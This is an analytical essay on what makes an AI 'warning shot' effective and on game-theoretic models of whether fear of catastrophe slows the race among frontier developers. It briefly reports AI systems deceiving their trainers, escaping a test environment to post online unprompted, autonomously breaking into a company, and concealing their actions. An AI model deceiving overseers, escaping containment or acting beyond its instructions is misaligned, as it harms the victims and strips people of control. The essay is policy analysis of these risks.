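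Her example is ChatGPT. She had followed the debate among linguists and computer scientists about whether a machine could ever use language as people do. When she saw ChatGPT do it, she concluded at once that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. She compares her earlier beliefs to a row of dominoes, ready to fall once something knocked over the first one.

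People can know beforehand what an event would mean and still be surprised by it, because they may think it unlikely to happen. The minister who gave the blackout a 20% chance could reach the 50% limit only if they had been certain that a blackout would come if AI were dangerous. Surprise made a large change of mind possible, but the change also depended on what the minister already believed about blackouts and danger.

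ChatGPT also shows the limits of Elmore's account, because many engineers and investors understood its significance as quickly as she did and decided to build more systems like it. Experts can also fail to recognize a warning sign. Elmore says that when researchers at Anthropic found a model deceiving its trainers in an experiment, experts argued about whether this was really the warning sign they had agreed on.

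### Why one break-in got attention

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, looks at why OpenAI's July break-in alarmed American politicians when several similar events had not. In one of these, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, a Chinese state hacking group used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. From December to February, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish, was discovered on 1 July.

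According to the essay, presentation probably explains much of the difference. The developers themselves said the July incidents mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document, and only little-known security firms had published the details of the Mexican attacks.

The Chinese operation is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic announced it prominently and it made front pages, yet interest in Washington faded within a month. A better explanation may be that people could blame the hackers, as they could in Mexico. Mythos acted without instruction but had no comparable victim. In the July break-in, an AI acted on its own, the victim was an outside company, and the developer admitted what had happened. The break-in was also technically more serious, as the essay acknowledges, because the model exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

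One success is too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The earlier incidents may also have helped by preparing officials to understand the later one.

### Adding up the chances

Some invented numbers show how demanding the eight criteria are. Suppose that an event has happened and a policy response is ready, so that six criteria remain. Give the event a 70% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all six is

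0.7^6 ≈ 12%

If five such events happen, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.12)^5 ≈ 47%

So someone could reasonably expect each event to fail and still think there was nearly an even chance that one of the five would work.

The 12% chance depends heavily on treating all six criteria as essential. The paper itself accepts that society might wake up to the danger without a sudden event, though it considers this much harder. If an event could miss any one criterion and still succeed, its chance would be 42%, and the chance of at least one success in five events would be 93%.

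The criteria also affect one another. A deadlier pandemic makes a stronger impression but leaves governments less able to think about AI, and a more impressive weapon makes generals want it more. When doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another, the chance of meeting all six can be below 12%.

The 47% also assumes that one event's failure doesn't affect the next event's chances. If people instead get used to such events, and each failure halves the next one's chance, the chances run 12%, 6%, 3% and so on. The chance of at least one success in five then falls to 21%, and even an endless series of events would raise it only to about 22%. If each failure instead draws attention to the problem and raises the next event's chance by half, the fifth event has a 60% chance, and the chance of at least one success in five reaches 87%.

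### Normalisation and attention

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way a failed alarm weakens the next. They call it *The Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm before the technology justifies it, and others rightly dismiss it. They then remember the worry as foolish, so it is hard to raise again even after the technology has improved.

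Normalisation also happens when the early alarm was justified. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* compares this with what accident investigators call the normalisation of deviance. After a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant, investigators usually find many earlier warnings, which people had incentives to ignore as long as nothing bad happened.

Growing dependence on AI could have the same effect. If hospitals and banks rely on an AI system by the time it does something alarming, switching it off may look more dangerous than patching it. Stopping would then be more disruptive after each event than after the last, even if people were just as frightened.

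Attention can also build up over time. In September, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) explained the change in what politicians would say using the Overton window, the range of positions they can safely hold. Ideas that once sounded fringe can move into this range when people hear them often enough.

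Repeated incidents can make an idea more respectable while drawing less attention themselves. Politicians may find it easier to say that AI could cause extinction even as they pay less attention to each new escape from a laboratory. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether each event is visibly worse than the last and whether it has a lasting result, such as a new law or more people who want one. AI is improving quickly, so later incidents may become worse faster than people can get used to them, though that would also leave less time to respond.

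Rachit Dubey found that people reset their idea of what is normal every few years, so a series of small changes doesn't alarm them even when the total change is dramatic. His experiments suggest that presenting the change as a yes-or-no outcome can counter this. People felt more urgency when they saw whether a lake had frozen each year than when they saw a temperature curve.

A severity scale could give AI incidents similarly clear thresholds. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) expect humans to lose control of AI gradually, and their *Q&A* (2026) proposes five levels of warning. At level 3, several worrying signs may have appeared together, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, people may be starting to lose that ability, and the system may be concealing what it does. Policymakers who used this scale would not have to wait for one spectacular event,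 but they would have to act at level 3, when the case for acting is still easy to dispute.

### What the grading leaves out

The grades are judgements, and others could reasonably grade the same events differently. The paper favours a halt and counts only a response that restrains AI development as a success, so a modest law that others would welcome may count as a failure. Its criteria also aren't based on a comparison of shocks that changed policy with shocks that didn't.

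The list of eight criteria omits a useful property, the event's relevance to the problem that activists want to solve. The research group AI Impacts rated past warning signs on this property when it catalogued them. The bioweapon attack that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine could meet all eight criteria without being relevant to that problem, and people might respond by limiting who can use AI while the race continues as before.

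The paper names several kinds of event for future work, including job losses and rogue AI systems. By its criteria, job losses would probably do well on backlash, since people who lose their jobs to AI have no reason to want more of it. They would do worse on suddenness and attribution, because layoffs spread over months and employers can blame the economy. Workers might also demand limits on where employers use AI, which would not by itself stop anyone from training a more capable model.

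Rogue agents look more promising than any of the five events in the table. As with the July break-in, people can't easily blame a human attacker, and building a stronger model isn't an obvious remedy. Their main weakness is that a break-in affects few people's daily lives. An escape that shut down hospitals would make a much stronger impression, but it might come too late.

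## Models of whether fear of disaster weakens the incentive to race

Two recent papers disagree about whether an event that frightened everyone who runs a frontier developer would make them less keen to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; current draft May 2026) concludes that the size of a possible disaster makes no difference to the decision to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that states which fear a disaster enough will want a moratorium for selfish reasons.

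Both papers assume rational, self-interested players, and their main algebra is sound. They disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a player makes a disaster less likely by holding back.

### How the disaster cancels out

Tan imagines two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The leader deploys first, and the other player becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

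- V is the value of the AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value, which is close to zero if the winner takes everything.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe.
- D is what each player loses in a disaster.
- I is what the leader spends on deploying.

The payoffs are then

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower deployed nothing but still loses D in a disaster, because the disaster is global. A player wants to lead whenever leading pays more than following, so only the difference matters:

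leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The severity of the disaster, D, no longer affects the decision. Players are indifferent when V = I / ((1 − 2S)π), and they deploy if the value of the AGI, V, is higher than that.

For example, suppose an AGI is worth 1, is 85% likely to be safe and costs 0.1 to deploy in a winner-takes-all race. Leading is worth 0.75 more than following. If a disaster causes a loss of 5, the leader expects to break even and the follower to lose 0.75. If it causes a loss of 10, the leader expects to lose 0.75 and the follower 1.5. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss because they expect to lose more by waiting. The region grows as the loss from a disaster increases.

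In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of disaster is only a reason not to strike. The worse the disaster would be, the less attractive striking becomes.

In the suicide region, both players would prefer that nobody deployed, which would leave each of them with 0. Tan's model excludes this option because it describes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. If a player instead sees a chance q that its rival will wait too, then in the example waiting has an expected payoff of −0.15D(1 − q), and deploying has one of 0.75 − 0.15D. Waiting is better if q is greater than 5/D. With D at 10, the player needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will wait, and greater fear lowers that threshold, as it did for the two developers in the earlier example. D therefore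 cancels out only for a player who is sure that its rival will deploy.

### Why a warning could speed up the race

In Tan's model, a warning shot raises the players' estimates of D. Since D cancels out, they carry on as before.

The result gets worse if each player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. When the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading becomes

leader − follower = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

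Suppose each player thinks its own AGI is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, though at least one of them must be wrong. Leading is then worth 0.75 + 0.1D, so a warning that raises D from 1 to 10 raises the value of leading from 0.85 to 1.75. Once D is above 1, each player would rush to deploy even an AGI with no value, just to stop the other from deploying first. Tan calls the 0.1D term the "saviour premium", and notes that the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified building AI partly by the need to keep less careful rivals from leading.

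This makes it matter more whom people blame for an incident. If they blame one company, its rivals may conclude that the company is less safe than they thought, which gives them a reason to hurry. The company might also lose confidence in its own AGI. If it decided that its AGI was only 75% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%, leading would be worth 0.65 − 0.1D to it, and it would rather follow once D exceeded 6.5.

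An incident that lowered everyone's confidence equally would do little to weaken the incentive to race. If all players cut their estimate of π from 85% to 70%, the advantage of leading would fall only from 0.75 to 0.60, and it would fall because the prize had become less likely, not because a disaster had become more likely.

### Payments that don't cancel

According to Tan, a warning shot will work only if it is severe enough to make governments or the players change the payoffs. One way to change them is to make the leader post collateral before deploying, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower posts nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel out between them. Tan calculates that the liability must be 2D, twice the loss from global ruin, to make the leader as cautious as someone who cared about both players' losses. Tan admits that nobody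 could post that much, but a smaller sum would still make deploying less attractive.

The sum might be much smaller than Tan's equation suggests. In the equation, the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. The example puts that chance at 15%, so the liability must be 5 to cancel the 0.75 advantage of leading. But in the paper's text, the leader forfeits the collateral for any uncertified deployment, whether or not anything goes wrong, so collateral of 0.75 would be enough. That is still three-quarters of the value of an AGI, and somebody would have to be able to collect it from the most powerful company or state in the world.

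The other change is to share the gains through what Tan and others call a windfall clause. If the follower receives half of the AGI's value, nobody gains by going first. In the example, a 44% share is enough to remove the advantage. This looks more affordable than the collateral, but the loser has to trust the winner to pay after the winner has gained overwhelming power.

Tan also considers monitoring, which can calm a race while everyone knows AGI is far off. Near the end, monitoring may intensify the race, because a player who sees that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with sharing.

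### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been through peer review. It uses four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
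- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means that a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the contest is. When it is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

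C can be greater than 1, so the harm from a disaster can outweigh the gain from a safe win. Roussel and colleagues say this sets their model apart from an influential 2016 model, which used a quantity called enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that enmity determines how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of disaster if a racing state wins, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. However, a state that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win.

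Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states do the same thing, and let B = 0.15/σ stand for the boost that a state gets from racing against a pausing rival. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when

C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^−B)(1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, it prefers to pause when

C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Both states race if C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does.

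An uneven race can be easier to stop. Suppose that σ is still 0.1 but the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. Once C exceeds 1.35, the frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races, because it would still win 62% of the time. The laggard won't pause until C exceeds 3.56. At C = 2, the frontrunner therefore pauses while the laggard races to catch up ("Subversion" in the paper's terms). If a shock then raised C to 4, both would pause without needing to trust each other, because the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would know this and prefer to pause too.

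Some behavioural evidence suggests that laggards are harder to restrain. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's recklessness could lead the other to act recklessly too.

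A shock would affect C most directly, but it could also change the other variables. The table shows how much fear two evenly matched states need under different conditions.

| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |

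A frightening event could make a pause less likely by reducing uncertainty. Two states with C at 1 and σ at 0.2 would each be willing to pause if the other did. Suppose an AI system then does something alarming that also persuades them that superintelligence is within reach and that a small lead will decide who gets it. If C rises to 1.5 but σ falls to 0.1, both states fear disaster more than before, yet each will now race even if the other pauses.

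C is also a ratio, so an event that makes superintelligence look twice as dangerous and twice as valuable leaves C unchanged. This is a real possibility, because the abilities that make an AI system frightening are often the ones that make it useful.

### The same numbers in both models

The next table shows the gain from racing instead of holding back. In both models the prize is worth 1, the winner takes all of it, and a racer who wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. In Tan's model, deploying also lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1. In the other model, the two states are evenly matched and σ is 0.1.

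| Cost of disaster | Tan | Roussel and colleagues, rival pauses | Roussel and colleagues, rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −1.03 | −0.03 |

Fear of disaster discourages racing only to the extent that holding back makes a disaster less likely. In Tan's basic model, the chance of disaster is 15% whether a player leads or follows, so fear does not change the gain from racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races against a pausing rival raises the chance of disaster from 0 to about 12%, so fear has a large effect. If the rival is already racing, joining in raises the chance only from about 12% to 15%, so fear has much less effect. A player that thinks it is safer than its rival believes that racing reduces the danger, so fear strengthens its incentive to race.

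The answer therefore depends on what restraint would achieve, which is an empirical question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If so, a joint pause could make everyone much safer. But if one developer waits alone with a rival just behind it, that may only change which company causes the disaster. Tan's assumption seems closer to the truth when a developer acts alone, and that of Roussel and colleagues when developers act together. The stag hunt in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* allows for both results, because each developer's better choice depends on what its rival does.

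Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They assume that faster development produces a riskier AGI, and find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of being first, although countries may still race. Tan replies that their model describes countries that haven't started racing yet.

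Roussel and colleagues make the very generous assumption that a mutual pause removes all risk of disaster. Somebody still builds superintelligence in their equations, so the pause is a slow, completely safe race rather than an indefinite halt. If pausing slowed states just as much but reduced the risk only from 15% to 10%, C would have to be about 6, instead of 1.59, for evenly matched states to join a mutual pause. The fear required therefore depends heavily on what states would do with the extra time.

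### Whether acceleration is the only equilibrium

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) tries to explain why people still work long hours when an hour's work produces about eight times as much as it did in 1930. It then applies that explanation to AI, claiming that the only equilibrium is for every developer to accelerate, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back.

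This follows from assuming dominance, meaning that each developer does better by accelerating, no matter what the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion does little more than restate that assumption. Dasdan accepts that without dominance there could be several equilibria, including one in which everyone cooperates.

The argument that acceleration is the dominant strategy in AI, meaning a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, is weak. Dasdan points out that a developer whose rivals hold back can take a decisive lead, and that one whose rivals accelerate must keep up or become obsolete. Both points ignore the risk of disaster. Yet to show that everyone would benefit from restraint, the paper argues that the danger gives winning a negative value, even for the winner. If that were also true for a developer racing alone, it would do better to hold back when its rivals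 did, and acceleration would no longer be dominant.

Dasdan could reply that a lone racer has time to be careful, or that developers don't take the danger into account. Dasdan does doubt that they do. But if the second reply is right, acceleration is the only equilibrium because developers aren't afraid enough, and a shock might change that.

One of Dasdan's examples, the bank run, also fails to show dominance. Depositors gain by withdrawing their money if they think others will, but they have no reason to withdraw it if everyone else stays calm, so calm is stable too. The paper notes that deposit insurance largely solved the problem by removing the reason to panic. This gives hope that new rules could stop a race, though a government backed the insurance.

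Dasdan's main evidence from recent events is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how fast an arms race can move. But extra drones don't endanger the army that uses them in the way that superintelligence might endanger its developer, so the war is poor evidence about a danger that both sides share.

### Fear that counts only in part

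A developer that fears disaster may still take only part of the risk into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. A company that speeds up improves its odds of winning the prize but makes a disaster more likely for all three, and it considers only its own losses.

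In Gan's main scenario, racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If the companies no longer compete for the prize but each still ignores its rivals' losses, more than 90% of the gap between these probabilities closes. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same change closes 69% of the corresponding gap. One company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

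Like Tan, Gan finds that the prize does most to keep the race going, but this result follows partly from how Gan sets up the model. Gan assumes that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research, then calculates how strongly they must respond to the contest to make that choice. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other incentives can't explain. Gan describes the numbers as inputs to a scenario, not estimates.

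### What the models can't measure

All these models show what follows from assumptions about payoffs. Together, they refute the claims that a big enough danger must make rational players stop and that rational players must race whatever the danger. But none of them measures how much a government values winning, how much it fears disaster, or how much it thinks a pause would reduce the risk.

Recent history doesn't settle these questions either. Tan considers the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, amid expert warnings, consistent with the cancellation result. Roussel and colleagues look at warnings and policies from 2023 onwards, including an international declaration on AI risks and new government safety institutes, and conclude that states are getting closer to wanting a moratorium. Both could be right about what happened, since states would race if fear has no effect, as in Tan's model, or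 if they aren't yet afraid enough, as in the other model.

A better test would be a case where one developer becomes more afraid and slows down while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's delay in training its next model comes close, and is hard to explain with Tan's basic model, in which fear alone never slows anyone. But a delay of about six weeks may reduce Anthropic's chance of winning very little. A delay long enough to give up the lead would be much stronger evidence against the model.

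## Models in which both racing and pausing can last

In most of the models above, each player chooses once between racing and holding back, so the models can't represent a small change of speed such as a six-week delay. Real developers can slow down, see how their rivals respond and speed up again. A shock could therefore turn a race into a lasting pause only if racing and pausing could each last under the same conditions. If only racing can last, developers who stop in a panic will soon start again.

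### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability grows as it develops AI and stays the same while it pauses. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster could arrive and permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises.

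The firms can either race forever or pace, advancing along the threshold at speed g without ever facing the hazard. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader eventually stops and waits for safety to catch up, unless safety is too far behind. Firms tied a little above the threshold both pause until safety catches up, but firms tied far above it race.

Suppose that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. What can last, when the firms start tied at the threshold, depends on two cutoffs:

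lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

Each cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. When both firms slow, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's growth, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses (1 − g)α. The middle range exists only because each firm's growth reduces its rival's profit, and it widens as that effect gets stronger.

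With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and two racing firms nearly triple their profits in one unit of time. Permanent pacing is impossible if the chance of disaster in that time is below 39%, and permanent racing is impossible if it is above 63%. So firms whose profits are growing fast must expect a very high risk of disaster before they will restrain themselves. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about the profits they would lose in a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if executives also cared about everyone else's losses or their own lives.

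One example shows how little may separate racing and pausing. The hazard grows with distance, and its overall effect is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a small lead, and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, versus 0.345 if it had never slowed. If the rival paces instead, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it is more than about 17% confident that the rival will join it.

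However, the leader has to give up its lead, which is a lot to ask of American developers who fear that Chinese ones will overtake them.

Below the lower cutoff, confidence does not keep firms pacing. A firm that races from the threshold faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. Each firm will therefore abandon the pace if joint racing pays more than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms are impatient to prove that permanent racing is the only possible outcome from a tie at the threshold, even when firms can reward and punish each other's past behaviour. The firms' discount rate on future profits, plus the hazard, must exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example.

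### Alarms that come too late

Firms above the threshold that pause remain in danger until safety catches up, and the further above it they are, the longer that takes. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the greatest distance above the threshold at which tied firms will still pause. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard.

| Hazard | Greatest distance at which tied firms pause |
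| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Suppose two firms are racing at a distance of 0.10 and estimate the hazard at 0.9. An alarm that raises their estimate to 2 makes them pause. If the same alarm comes when they are at 0.15, they keep racing, and at 0.20 no level of alarm will stop them. Racing firms move from 0.10 to 0.15 in a tenth of a unit of time, or about five weeks if the unit is a year.

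Very high hazards shrink the range of conditions in which firms pause, because a firm that expects disaster before the pause ends has little reason to give up profits now.

These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. If the hazard keeps rising with distance, continuing to race looks worse, though there is still a point beyond which tied firms race. The model also assumes that firms can't withdraw capabilities they have already built. A real developer could take a dangerous system offline, which would cost it revenue but reduce the danger immediately. A late alarm might therefore still work if it led developers to switch off existing systems as well as stop building new ones.

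If safety progress speeds up, with g rising from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. The greatest distance at which tied firms pause also rises from 0.06 to about 0.15, slightly more than if the hazard had risen to 2. A shock that brought money and people into safety research could therefore do as much as one that doubled everyone's fear, provided that the research speeds up soon enough. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, even safety progress almost as fast as racing doesn't rule out permanent racing, because the racers never get far enough above the threshold to be in much danger.

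Greater patience also favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards that come later in a race. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

The same economists had already described a more troubling kind of danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider a hazard that remains for good even after every firm has stopped. In that case a firm stops only when

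growth in profit from scaling ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ is the present hazard, λ′ is how fast further scaling would raise it, and r is the discount rate. Let scaling raise profits at a rate of 0.3, with r and λ′ both at 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the firm stops. If an incident convinces the firm that λ is really 0.4, the right-hand side falls to 0.2 and the firm races. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

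The effect of an alarming event therefore depends on what people learn from it. Evidence that the next generation of models would be much more dangerous than the present one raises λ′ and encourages stopping. But if people learn that the present generation is already very dangerous, and that nobody can undo this, λ rises, which may discourage stopping.

### What rivals can see

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice until later that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag to their pacing model. In the middle range of hazards, pacing lasts only if the lag is short, because a firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival's later response can't take away. With the illustrative values, and each firm threatening to race once it detects that the other has stopped pacing, pacing can last with a lag of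 up to 0.27 units of time at a hazard of 0.75 and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. A higher hazard therefore lets pacing last with a longer lag, and a shorter lag lets it last at a lower hazard. Evaluators embedded in the companies, as Amodei proposes, would shorten the lag.

Gan models an extreme form of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. None can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Publishing would also give the findings to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, so models with two firms may understate how hard restraint is.

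More openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also worries that the other is a type that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm's confidence that its rival isn't this type "trust". At the lowest levels of trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.

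A firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both can stop on a date they know in advance. In the paper's numerical example, if news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the rival (taking the model's unit of time as a year), stopping first requires about 17% trust, while stopping on a known date requires only about 9%. A shock can therefore help even without causing fear, because an event that everyone notices can give both firms an obvious moment to stop and so roughly halve the trust required.

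If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes easier, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also becomes more tempting to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. With trust at about 8%, a joint stop can work when the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, but fails when it takes between seven months and 2.3 years. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring after an incident could therefore make matters worse if it shortened the delay only to between those two thresholds, although this happens only in a narrow range of low trust.

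Executives' statements are weak evidence of trust. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor did too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Both were describing a game in which pausing together is an equilibrium. But an executive who meant to keep racing could have given the same answer without giving anything up.

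### Warnings that rivals don't believe

In the models so far, firms agree about how large the hazard is. In practice, the developer with the most advanced AI system often sees the evidence first and has to persuade rivals who know that it would benefit if they slowed down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* addresses this problem. Two laboratories each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The abstract, published on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the results without equations.

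One result is a hysteresis trap, in which the system's current behavior depends on its past. The laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action.

Under the earlier condition for pausing, confidence above 2/L, past behaviour can create such a trap. A developer in the middle of a race might think its rival has a 20% chance of pausing, so it won't pause unless the expected loss L is above 10. A developer already in a working pause might be 80% confident that its rival will keep pausing, so it will stay in the pause as long as L is above 2.5. A warning that puts L at 5 would therefore sustain a pause but couldn't start one. If this is right, starting a pause is the hardest part, and even a short joint pause would be valuable because it would lower the alarm needed to continue.

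The other result is about exaggeration. A laboratory may select its most frightening evidence to make a warning seem more severe, but if rivals suspect this, they trust all such evidence less. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is grave. A laboratory facing a grave danger always publishes an alarming report. If the danger is moderate, it picks out its worst results half the time and publishes a report that looks just as alarming. After reading the report, the rival's confidence that the danger is grave should be

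0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

If the rival could check the evidence well enough to catch nine in ten of the exaggerated reports, its confidence in the warning would rise to 83%, high enough to make it worth acting on.

This is why the abstract concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify it themselves. But a rival that can nearly reproduce the evidence probably has a nearly equal model, so warnings would be most believable when the race is closest and each developer has the most to fear from slowing down. A leader far ahead could slow down with less risk but would struggle to convince anyone else. Sharing access with outside evaluators could reduce this problem. So could an incident with an outside victim, because the victim can examine its own records. A real break-in can therefore be more convincing than a laboratory result, even if the laboratory result is more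 alarming.

### Private worry and public news

Even if every developer believes a warning, each may doubt that the others do. Game theorists study this problem with "global games", in which players see slightly different evidence about their situation. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with a simple game that Carlsson and van Damme published in 1993. The players in that game decide whether to invest, but it works equally well with pausing as the risky choice. In this version, θ is the strength of the case for pausing.

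| | The other pauses | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You pause | θ | θ − 1 |
| You race | 0 | 0 |

If both players know θ exactly, and know that they both know it, two outcomes are stable when θ is between 0 and 1. When θ is above 1, each player would pause even if the other did not, and when it is below 0, neither would pause.

If each player has only a private estimate of θ with a small random error, there are no longer two stable outcomes. The only strategy that survives is to pause if your estimate is above 0.5 and race if it is below. If both players used a cutoff of 0.3 instead, a player whose estimate was exactly 0.3 would think the other's estimate was equally likely to be higher or lower. Pausing would then be worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so racing would be better. The same reasoning rules out every cutoff except 0.5. At θ = 0.4, two players with accurate private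 estimates will therefore almost certainly race, although both would gain 0.4 by pausing together.

This reasoning needs some chance that the danger is so great that a player would pause alone, which the 2/L game rules out.

Public news affects what players do. In a version of the game that Morris and Shin analyse, players combine a private estimate with a public one that everyone can see. Suppose the two are equally reliable, with typical errors of about 0.37, so each player averages them. Suppose also that the public estimate is 0.5 and private estimates centre on 0.4. The table shows the effect of raising either figure by 0.1.

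| | Chance that a given developer pauses | Chance that both pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 39% | 15% |
| Private estimates rise by 0.1 | 50% | 25% |
| Public estimate rises by 0.1 | 97% | 93% |

Both changes raise a typical player's final estimate by 0.05. But only the public rise is common knowledge, so each player expects it to make the other more willing to pause. This makes pausing safer, which makes both players even more willing to pause. As a result, the final estimate a player needs in order to pause falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

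Public reassurance is just as powerful. If the public estimate fell by 0.1 instead, each developer's chance of pausing would drop to about 1%. A president who publicly dismissed the danger could therefore offset much private concern, even among people who didn't believe him.

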